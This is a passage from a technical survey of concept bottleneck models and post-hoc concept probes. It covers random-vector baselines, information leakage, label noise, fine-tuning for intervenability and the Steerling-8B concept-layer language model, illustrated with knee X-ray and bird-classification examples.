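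Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how often an edit could change the agent's next step. Editing the box-movement activations directly worked 86.3% of the time, and editing them through a probe worked 82.5% of the time. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Direct edits to the agent-movement activations scored low partly because those activations matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. Even so, the probe captured much less of the agent's movement plan than could be edited directly.

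A post-hoc edit can therefore work when the network has learned the concept and uses it. The Sokoban network was likely to learn these concepts because planning moves helps to solve the puzzle. The researchers could also check an edit against a whole sequence of moves, which an edit along the wrong direction would be unlikely to reproduce. But a doctor who edits a knee network sees only a new grade, and an edit that actually changes joint space can produce the same grade as one that changes bone spurs.

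## Adding concepts to a finished network

If edits to an unmodified network are unreliable, researchers can change the network. One group of methods inserts a layer of named concepts near the end and trains a new classifier on it. Another method retrains the later layers until they respond to edits. Both approaches need far fewer concept labels than a bottleneck model trained from scratch, but they replace part of the network the doctor was asking about.

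### Building a post-hoc bottleneck

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps the first part of a trained network and replaces its final classifier. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) introduced the method in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. It has three steps and an optional fourth:

1. Freeze the network and record its activations $h(x)$, usually just before the output.
2. Find a vector $v_i$ for each concept on a list, and compute the concept's score for each input, $s_i = v_i \cdot h(x) / \lVert v_i \rVert^2$.
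3. Train a sparse linear classifier, one with few non-zero weights, to predict the correct output from these scores.
4. If accuracy drops too much, add a residual path. This is a second linear classifier that reads the activations directly and corrects the errors of the first.

The concept labels can come from another dataset. For a skin-lesion network, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight concepts from a separate collection of skin images and fitted a concept activation vector to each, using 50 pairs of images. They also took concept vectors from CLIP, a model that encodes images and text in the same space. The vector for "stripes" is CLIP's encoding of the word, so nobody has to collect striped images. This works only if the frozen network is CLIP's own image encoder.

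Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) removed that restriction in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They asked the language model GPT-3 to list the features of each class, and used CLIP to score how well each training image matched each phrase. They then trained a linear layer on the frozen network so that each of its units followed CLIP's scores for one phrase, and discarded the units that followed them poorly on separate images. This last step is a useful test of whether the phrase can be decoded from the network, although it compares the unit with CLIP's scores and not with the concept itself.

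The table shows Yuksekgonul and colleagues' results with concepts from labelled datasets. The first three rows give accuracy and the last two give AUROC.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | With residual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| A hundred kinds of object | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Bird species | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
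| Skin lesions, second collection | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

They call the concepts-only model comparable to the original on every task except the one with a hundred kinds of object, but that is generous given the losses in the first and last rows. The label-free models lost 2 to 5 percentage points on five image datasets. On birds, both methods lost only about two points relative to the original network. Oikarinen and colleagues report 74.3% for their method and 59.6% for the earlier one, but the two papers give the original network's accuracy as 76.7% and 61.2%, respectively.

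The residual path recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it also makes accuracy useless as evidence about the concepts. Both classifiers are linear in the activations, so their sum is

$$\sum_i w_i s_i + r \cdot h(x) = \Big(\sum_i \frac{w_i v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2} + r\Big) \cdot h(x)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on concept $i$ and $r$ holds the residual weights. For any list of concepts, including a list of nonsense, some $r$ gives exactly the same predictions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual mostly changed predictions that were wrong, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

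### Random vectors instead of concepts

Even without a residual path, high accuracy does not show that the concept scores mean anything. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept vectors with random ones and trained only the final classifier. As they added more random vectors, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Named concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random vectors.

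The toy knee network shows why. Its output for "severe" is $3h_1$, where $h_1$ encodes joint narrowing and $h_2$ the side of the knee. Suppose two arbitrary vectors give the scores $s_1 = h_1 + 2h_2$ and $s_2 = h_1 - h_2$. Then

$$s_1 + 2s_2 = 3h_1$$

so a new classifier with weights 1 and 2 reproduces the original output exactly. If somebody labels the first score "bone spur" and the second "calcification", the model appears to grade knees by spurs plus twice the calcification, and no test of its grades will reveal the mistake.

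Schmalwasser and colleagues give a general version of this construction:

1. Suppose the activations vary in only $m$ directions, so that $h(x) = Uz$, where the columns of $U$ are those directions and $z$ holds $m$ numbers.
2. Stack $K$ random vectors as the rows of a matrix $P$. The scores are $s = P\,h(x) = PUz$.
3. This is $K$ equations in $m$ unknowns. If $K \ge m$, random vectors practically always determine the unknowns, and $z = (PU)^{\dagger} s$, where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, a matrix that solves the equations.
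4. Multiplying by $U$ recovers the activations. Applying the original final weights $W$ then gives the original output, $W U (PU)^{\dagger} s$.

$s$ is multiplied by a single fixed matrix, which a linear classifier can learn. Real activations probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. The number of random vectors needed then still depends mainly on the surface's dimension, but recovering the activations may require a non-linear classifier.

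In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) prove a related result without assuming a subspace. With $K$ random vectors and $d$ activations, the expected squared error in copying a linear classifier is at most proportional to $1 - K/d$, and it is zero once $K$ reaches $d$. Some published bottlenecks have more concepts than activations. The label-free model for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, has 4,505 concepts and 2,048 activations. Infinitely many sets of weights then give the same output, and the sparsity penalty determines which set the analyst sees.

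Sparsity limits the problem, because a classifier needs many random scores to reconstruct the activations. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare bottlenecks that use an average of five concepts per class. Their method takes concept labels from Grounding DINO, a model that has to locate the named feature in the image.

| Task and frozen network | Random vectors | Label-free | Labels from the object detector |
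|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| A hundred kinds of object, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, network trained on birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |

On the network trained on birds, random vectors beat the label-free concepts by 15 percentage points. That network already separates the species, so a few arbitrary combinations of its activations are presumably enough to identify a species. A bottleneck that clearly beats random vectors has scores that help tell the classes apart, but those scores may still not measure the concepts they are named after.

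Limiting the number of concepts also matters for readers of the explanation, who often look only at the five concepts with the largest weights. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all the other weights from a label-free bird model trained without the limit, 49% of its predictions changed. A list of its top five concepts is therefore a poor description even of the new model.

### Checking what the scores mean

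Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the scores on the generated images of coloured and textured shapes that Nicolson and colleagues had used. They trained a network on images with several objects, froze it, and built bottlenecks to classify images with a single object. Since every class is a known combination of shape, colour and texture, they could replace the trained classifier with the correct rule. If each score measures the concept it is named after, this rule should classify the images correctly.

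| Source of the concept labels | Concepts predicted correctly | Accuracy, trained classifier | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, single objects | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
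| True labels, a quarter of them flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy did not reveal the failures. With labels from Grounding DINO, the correct rule did barely better than guessing among the 36 classes, although the bottleneck predicted 85% of the concepts correctly. Each image has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent, and a bottleneck can score well while missing the ones that are present. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the detector's failure to its training on natural photographs, so the detector may do much better on birds.

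They also compared each concept vector with a reference vector fitted to the true labels. That comparison seems less reliable, because the bottleneck trained on randomly flipped labels predicted 98% of the concepts correctly even though its vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the reference vectors.

### When the concept images come from elsewhere

One source of error is dataset shift. A vector for "striped" fitted on abstract patterns may not detect stripes on the objects that the network has to classify. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a known bound on the error after such a shift:

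$$e_{\text{task}} \le e_{\text{probing}} + \tfrac{1}{2} D + \Omega + \lambda$$

Here $e_{\text{probing}}$ and $e_{\text{task}}$ are the concept errors on the probing dataset and on the task's own images, and $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of activations are. $\Omega$ accounts for limited sample size, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single probe on both datasets.

To estimate $D$, they train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and compute $D \approx 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is its error rate. $D$ is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. This requires no concept labels for the task's own images. The estimates had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy on the generated images, and above 0.85 in a comparison of bird photographs with a general image collection. The measure is better for ranking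 probing datasets than for guaranteeing a concept's accuracy, since at $D = 2$ the bound allows an error of 100%.

The calculation also treats $\lambda$ as negligible, which assumes that some probe predicts the concept well on both datasets. This assumption fails when the network has not learned the concept. In the toy network, the best probe for bone spurs relies on joint narrowing and is wrong for 20% of knees. If the probing dataset and the task have the same mix of knees, $D$ is 0, but $\lambda$ is 0.4.

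That probe would even count as faithful by Schmalwasser and colleagues' definition, which requires only the lowest possible error in predicting the concept from the activations on the task's images. No other probe on those activations has a lower error, so this one meets the definition even though it detects a stand-in feature instead of the concept. Their measures can show that a bottleneck's concept vector is worse than it could be, but not that the frozen network encodes the concept.

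### When a model supplies the labels

Using the task's own images avoids dataset shift, but a person or a model still has to label them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) finds that vision-language models' labels can differ considerably from experts' labels, depending on the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the pattern of labeling errors matters as well as their number.

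Let $c$ be the true label, $\tilde c$ the machine's label, $\hat c$ the probe's prediction and $a_j$ one activation. For a linear or logistic probe fitted to the machine's labels, the average of $(\hat c - \tilde c)\,a_j$ is zero for every $j$. The probe would also be the best fit to the true labels if the average of $(\hat c - c)\,a_j$ were zero. Since

$$\hat c - c = (\hat c - \tilde c) + (\tilde c - c),$$

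this requires the average of $(\tilde c - c)\,a_j$ to be zero. Mistakes that are unrelated to the activations therefore cancel out, whereas a model that reports a boat wherever there is water teaches the probe to detect water.

Random flips don't strictly meet this condition, because a flip can only remove a concept that is present or add one that is absent. They are harmless because they leave the two cases separable. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the average label is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent, so a cut-off of 0.5 still works.

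Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring both the size of the label errors and their correlation with the activations. Both measures require some true labels. All three labelling models made errors that correlated with the activations, on the generated images and on birds. But the average correlation was a poor guide to which model to use. Grounding DINO had the lowest average (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), so choosing by lowest correlation would favour Grounding DINO. When the correct rule replaced the classifier, the order was reversed, and DINOv3 did best.

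Better labels cannot help if the listed concepts are unsuitable. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) points out that concepts suggested by a language model may not predict the output or may not be learnable from the data. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead extracts concepts from the network's activations and has a multimodal language model name them. The network is then more likely to encode something for each concept, but the names can still be wrong.

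### Retraining the later layers so that edits work

Laguna and colleagues found that supplying correct concept values did not help an unmodified chest X-ray network. Their remedy, fine-tuning for intervenability, leaves out the bottleneck and trains the network on edited activations. For each labelled example, they choose half of the concepts at random, set them to their true values, and search for nearby activations $z'$ that match according to a probe. They then adjust the later layers $g$ to minimise the prediction error after the edit:

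$$E\big[L_y(g(z'), y)\big]$$

The first part of the network, $h$, and the probe stay fixed. A more general version adds the prediction error on unedited activations, $L_y(g(h(x)), y)$, and also lets $h$ change, but this would require refitting the probe as the activations changed. Laguna and colleagues did not test that version.

Fine-tuning trains the later layers to use whatever value an edit sets along the probe's direction. This can work even for a concept that $h$ does not encode, because the true value comes from the label, not the image. Because the first part of the network is fixed, fine-tuning cannot improve the network's own detection of concepts. The AUROC of probes for the chest X-ray concepts barely changed.

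On artificial data whose output depended only on the listed concepts, edits to the fine-tuned network improved its predictions about as much as edits to a bottleneck model trained from the start. Edits to the fine-tuned network still had a clear effect when Laguna and colleagues used about 50 labelled validation examples, or 0.5% of the set. On animal photographs, the fine-tuned networks did better than the bottleneck models.

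The most useful result came from the chest X-rays, where correct concept values clearly improved the predictions after fine-tuning. Even without edits, the AUROC for detecting any finding rose from 0.789 to 0.808, compared with 0.765 for a bottleneck model trained from the start. The extra training data alone probably doesn't explain this gain, because fine-tuning the network on the same examples to predict both the concepts and the output gave 0.785. But on birds, fine-tuning visibly lowered performance when no concepts were edited. Laguna and colleagues attribute this to a weak association between the bird concepts and what the original network had learned.

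### Correct values that make predictions worse

A doctor's list of concepts will rarely include everything that matters for a diagnosis. To study this, Laguna and colleagues generated artificial records in which 120 yes-or-no concepts determined the output, and gave the methods labels for only 30 of them. The original network predicted the output better than a bottleneck model trained from scratch, because it could also use information about the other 90. Fine-tuning kept this advantage and made edits more effective, but supplying the true values of the 30 concepts to the post-hoc bottleneck made its predictions worse.

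The toy network suggests how this can happen. If radiologists grade by narrowing alone, inserting true spur values along the network's false "bone spur" vector makes its grades worse. A post-hoc bottleneck that lists only "bone spur" fails in the same way, because its "bone spur" score measures narrowing. A doctor's accurate correction to that score removes the information about narrowing that the new classifier was using.

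Laguna and colleagues likewise suspect that the scores carried information beyond their concepts. This problem, known as leakage, also affects bottlenecks trained from the start. A residual path did not solve it. On both chest X-ray datasets, correcting the concepts in a post-hoc bottleneck helped slightly at best and sometimes made things worse. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar failure in a label-free bottleneck, whose accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers set every concept to its true value.

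Yuksekgonul and colleagues had proposed a different kind of edit, which corrects the model for all inputs at once by deleting the weight of a concept it should not use. In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024) largely reproduced the original accuracy results but not the benefits of these edits. When the training photographs contained a misleading concept, deleting its weight raised accuracy by only 0.0002. In a user study, deletions chosen by people lowered accuracy from 0.822 to 0.733, while random deletions lowered it to 0.741.

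### Which model the concepts explain

A post-hoc bottleneck shares its first part with the original network, but it is a new model, and its concepts do not explain the original's decisions. Its classifier was trained to predict the correct labels rather than the original's outputs. Even if both models are 90% accurate, they can disagree on up to 20% of inputs.

The new model and the original can also use different concepts. Suppose a knee network encodes bone spurs in a third activation, but its final layer gives that activation a weight of zero. Radiologists use spurs when grading, so a new classifier trained on their grades may give the spur score a large weight. Bone spurs would then raise the new model's grade but have no effect on the original's. Training the new classifier to copy the original's outputs would make their outputs more similar, but a classifier using random scores can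 also copy those outputs, so a close match would not show which concepts the original uses.

The same applies to fine-tuning. The chest X-ray network's improvement after retraining is evidence only about the retrained version, so its earlier failure to benefit from correct concept values is still evidence about the original. A hospital could reasonably replace the original with the retrained version or a post-hoc bottleneck. If it chose the bottleneck, the weights would show how the scores produce each diagnosis, but the hospital would still need labelled X-rays from its own patients to check what each score detects.

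## Teaching the concepts during training

A hospital that trains its own network can label concepts such as bone spurs in the training X-rays and penalise the network for predicting them wrongly. The network must then encode something that predicts each label. But the unit for "bone spur" can also contain information about other things, so this supervision doesn't guarantee that a unit represents only the concept it is labelled with.

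### Three training schemes

In a concept bottleneck model, let $h$ be the part that turns an X-ray $x$ into predicted concepts and $g$ the part that turns those into a grade. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train them:

- Independent: train $h$ to predict the concept labels, and separately train $g$ on the radiologists' true concept values.
- Sequential: train $h$ first, then train $g$ on its predictions.
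- Joint: train both parts at once.

For each example, the joint scheme minimises

$$L_y\big(g(h(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_j\big(h_j(x), c_j\big)$$

where $L_y$ is the error in the output, $L_j$ is the error in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary training, and as it grows, it approaches the sequential scheme.

| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error rate) |
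|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Ordinary network that also predicts the concepts | 0.425 | 0.162 |

The joint bottleneck model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on X-rays, but it made 2.4 percentage points more errors on birds. The network in the last row is a fairer comparison because it also learned from the concept labels but did not have to compute its output from the concepts. On birds, its error rate was 3.7 points lower than the joint model's and 1.3 points lower than the ordinary network's, so learning from the labels improved accuracy but the bottleneck's restriction reduced it. However, overwriting a concept in the network in the last row has no effect on its output.

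Concept whitening, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, aligns concepts with single dimensions of a layer without making the output depend on the concepts alone. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, describe how it works. The layer first removes the correlations between its activations. It then rotates them so that examples of each concept score as highly as possible along one chosen dimension:

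$$h' = Q\,W\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $W$ makes the dimensions uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1, and $Q$ is the rotation, which keeps them uncorrelated. Dimensions not assigned to a concept can hold other information.

Concepts in real data are often correlated, so a layer with uncorrelated dimensions cannot match them all exactly. If bone spurs and narrowed joints have a correlation of 0.6 and the layer treats them equally, each dimension can have a correlation of at most 0.95 with its own concept. At that maximum, it also has a correlation of 0.32 with the other concept.

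### How a concept unit comes to hold something else

Leakage occurs when a concept unit contains information that its concept does not. Suppose radiologists grade a knee 1 if its joint is narrowed and 0 if it is wide, but "bone spur" is the only labelled concept. As in the earlier toy dataset, 80% of knees with spurs and 20% of knees without them have narrowed joints. If the unit outputs 1 for a spur and 0 otherwise, the best predictions of the grade from its output are 0.8 and 0.2, with an average squared error of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$.

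Joint training can do better by shifting the unit slightly:

| Knee | Output of the "bone spur" unit |
|---|---|
| Spur, narrowed joint | 1.1 |
| Spur, wide joint | 0.9 |
| No spur, narrowed joint | 0.1 |
| No spur, wide joint | −0.1 |

Rounding these numbers gives the correct spur label every time. A small non-linear network can also recover the narrowing from them and grade every knee correctly. The shift adds $0.1^2 \lambda = 0.01\lambda$ to the concept penalty, so it lowers the total loss whenever $\lambda$ is below 16. For a shift of size $\varepsilon$, the condition is $\lambda \varepsilon^2 < 0.16$. A larger $\lambda$ therefore requires a smaller shift, but some shift will still lower the loss as long as $g$ can detect tiny differences.

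The leak also makes corrections unreliable. If a doctor sets the unit to 1 to confirm a spur, that value is halfway between the codes for a narrowed and a wide joint. The grade then depends on $g$'s output for a value that did not occur in training.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) jointly trained bottleneck models on the real knee X-rays, using just one of the ten concepts at a time. They compared each model with a predictor that received the radiologist's true value for the same concept. The joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, while the predictor's errors ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tenth concept was among the least informative, giving an error of 0.80 when the predictor received its true value, yet the joint model trained with it had the lowest error, 0.44. An ordinary network does about equally well without any concept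 labels, so the single concept unit in that joint model must have held most of what the network could extract about the grade.

Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended. In favour of sequential training, the sequential models' errors were close to those of the predictor with true values. But on birds, the importance of each concept in a sequential model only partly matched its importance in a predictor with true values. The $R^2$ was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.24 for joint models. On X-rays, the sequential models did slightly better than the predictor for nine of the ten concepts, which suggests that they leak a little too.

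Mahinpei and colleagues show that sequential training can leak a lot of information. They trained a network to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using images that contained neither digit, and then trained a second network to tell odd from even digits using only the two predicted probabilities. The true concept labels were always "absent", so they could not help, yet the second network reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted probabilities still varied with the digit's general appearance, which happened to carry information about whether it was odd or even. This is an extreme case because the first network never saw an example of either concept, but the leak occurred even though that network was not trained on the odd-or-even task.

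Another of their experiments asked a model to decide whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true. A model given the true values of only two concepts can reach an AUROC of at most 0.875, because the third decides the answer whenever the first two disagree. A jointly trained bottleneck with units for those two concepts reached 0.999. Each unit also predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75. Adding a spare unit did not reliably help, because that unit often failed to learn the missing concept.

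Whitening did not prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues could predict each of three digit concepts from any of the whitened representations, even though these were uncorrelated. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If $u$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $u$ and $u^2$ are uncorrelated, but $u$ determines $u^2$.

Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels influenced each bird concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs. They warn that such maps may be unsuitable for bottleneck models. The species-level labels of the bird data may also partly explain these results.

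### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy cannot detect leakage, since the shifted unit in the toy example is 100% accurate. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead measure how much more information a predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ contains about the output $y$ than the true concept $c_i$ does:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

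Here $I$ is mutual information and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the output. If half of the toy knees have spurs, the true spur label removes 28% of the uncertainty about the grade, and the shifted unit removes all of it. The score is therefore 0.72. A second score, ICL, makes a similar comparison between pairs of concepts.

The researchers compared two models trained on generated images of simple shapes, one with a concept weight of 0.1 and the other with 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every output correctly. But when the researchers supplied the true values of all the concepts, the second model's accuracy was 67 percentage points below the level those values make possible, while the first model reached that level. The leakage scores distinguished the two models without this intervention. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score CTL and the accuracy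 lost in this way ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest on skin images, so CTL is useful as a warning but only roughly predicts how a medical model will respond to corrections.

Parisini and colleagues identify four causes of leakage:

- The penalty for wrong concepts is too weak. Raising it reduced leakage but never to zero, and very high values harmed the main task.
- The units can represent more than the labels do, as when a continuous number stands for a yes-or-no concept.
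- The list of concepts is incomplete. Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons after the researchers removed some of the concepts.
- The final part is too simple for the task. Using a linear final part for a non-linear task increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

The last cause is awkward, because people often choose a linear final part to make the model easier to understand.

A low leakage score does not show that the output depends on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL for four designs, each trained once. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored about 0.1. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a related measure mostly on synthetic data and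 found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate the information.

### Removing the leak, or using it

The simplest remedy is to round each predicted concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to $g$, and to train $g$ on true labels. This removes the small shifts in the toy example, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a lot of information about an image.

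*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) keeps continuous units but adds a penalty for anything in them that the concept does not determine. In the usual design, outputs of 2 and 5 can both count as correct for "present", so the exact value can carry other information. The new method pulls the unit towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise barely obscures the difference of 6, but it hides small shifts. If narrowed and wide joints were equally common among knees with spurs, a shift of 0.1 in either direction would allow a correct guess about which one a knee had only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

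However, a unit that encodes only its own concept cannot make up for a concept missing from the list. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3% and predicted the 22 attributes almost as well as the bottleneck did.

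Such models often ignore corrections to their concepts. The proposed remedy adds a term to the training loss that measures the output error when every labelled concept is set to its true value. With this term, corrections improved the predictions. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were also among the five largest in the independent bottleneck, compared with 2.0 without the term.

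Espinosa Zarlenga takes this overlap as strong evidence that the two models use concepts similarly. The evidence seems weaker than that, because 500 small weights can have a large combined effect, and the unlabelled units probably account for most of the extra 26 percentage points. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that no model can fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. But if a bottleneck really uses only 22 concepts, they fully explain its answers, including the many wrong ones. A doctor who mainly wants accurate grades and a way to correct them should still prefer the leaky model. Putting the extra information in separate units at least makes it possible for the "bone spur" unit to represent bone spurs.

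### Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer

The largest test of concept supervision comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds models trained this way and so has a commercial interest in the result. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that fills in masked words in blocks of text. Nearly all of the 33,732 concepts in its library are topics.

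Because people could not label that many concepts by hand, a language model tagged 44 million passages, an automatic procedure grouped the tags into concepts, and another model then labelled about 11 billion passages. In a small blind study, people thought the machine-written concept names fitted the associated words better than names written by other people. The labels on individual passages are less reliable. A language model rated their relevance on unfamiliar text at an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the concept was at least minimally present.

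The concept layer sits just before the output and splits the activations into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for about 100,000 unnamed ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The last step is linear, so the score of each possible word $y$ splits in the same way, where $W_y$ is the word's set of output weights:

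$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that this decomposition is exact, which follows from defining $\varepsilon$ as whatever the other two parts leave over. The equation would also hold for random directions, as with the residual path in a post-hoc bottleneck, so training has to make the decomposition informative. Training therefore sometimes removes the residual and often replaces the model's concept predictions with the labelled concepts, which also discourages leakage. In the finished model, the concept layer accounted for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to a word's score. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it does not show how much the named ones explain.

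They also set two requirements for a faithful explanation. The first, agreement, is that the explanation must predict the effect of an edit before anyone makes it:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \widehat{\Delta \ell}_y| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the score, $\widehat{\Delta \ell}_y$ is the predicted change and $\xi$ is a tolerance. The second, validity, is that the edit must be of a kind that training covered.

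Agreement is a good test of whether an internal value affects the output, but not of what the value represents. In the toy knee network, the slope along the vector mislabelled "bone spur" predicts the effect of every edit exactly, even though the vector represents narrowing. Madsen and colleagues recognise this problem and separately require that a concept's description be accurate. Their example is a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender.

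Steerling-8B shows why validity matters, because edits to its concept directions were unreliable even though the model uses those directions by design. After the main training run, Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model's text towards 72 concepts by adding each concept's direction in earlier layers. On scales from 0 to 2, the concept appeared more strongly than when they asked for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the quality of the text was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). No edit strength worked for many of the rarer concepts. They attribute these problems to the lack of such edits in training, and added a steering phase to the next stage.

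The model trained with concept supervision was still competitive with open models of similar size. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of theirs, although those models were each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times more compute. This comparison cannot isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in their data and design.

The scaling experiments are better for that purpose, since they compare models with and without the layer across three orders of magnitude of compute. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer raises the loss by a small amount that stays fixed as compute grows. Models trained with more compute also scored better on predicting concepts and on separating named concepts from unnamed ones. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, close to the actual 2.72.

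The claim of a fixed offset is less secure than that prediction. In conventional models that predict one word at a time, the fitted curves give a lowest achievable loss of 1.19 with the concept layer and 1.86 without it. The concept layer restricts the model, so it is unlikely to lower the loss that much. Madsen and colleagues point out that the fixed library distorts the smallest models, where the concept layer can make up 89% of the parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. The curves are therefore weak evidence of how the concept layer affects loss in much larger models.

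### The practical case for post-hoc methods

Post-hoc methods remain attractive because they need no retraining. A hospital can fit a probe to a network it already uses if it has access to the activations, and a hundred labelled images may be enough for a first attempt. By contrast, the knee bottleneck needed values for ten concepts on tens of thousands of X-rays. For Steerling-8B, the main training run alone took about 161,000 GPU-hours, and Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees when concept training starts only after that run.

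Post-hoc methods also let researchers ask about concepts that nobody chose before training. For example, researchers found a direction that Llama-2-7B uses for birth year, though no one had to list that concept before training the model. A bottleneck requires someone to choose the concepts in advance, and an omission either lowers accuracy or encourages leakage. Parisini and colleagues suggest checking the list first by training several classifiers on the true concept values alone. If none of them predicts the output well and no further labels are available, they advise against using a concept-based model for that task.

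Because post-hoc methods let an analyst choose any concept after training, the analyst can ask about one the network never learned and still get a plausible answer. Training on the concept makes that less likely, and it seems worthwhile when the same few concepts matter in every case and specialists already record them, as in knee grading. Post-hoc analysis is still necessary, since someone has to check the units for leakage, and a doctor may well ask about a concept the network was not trained on.
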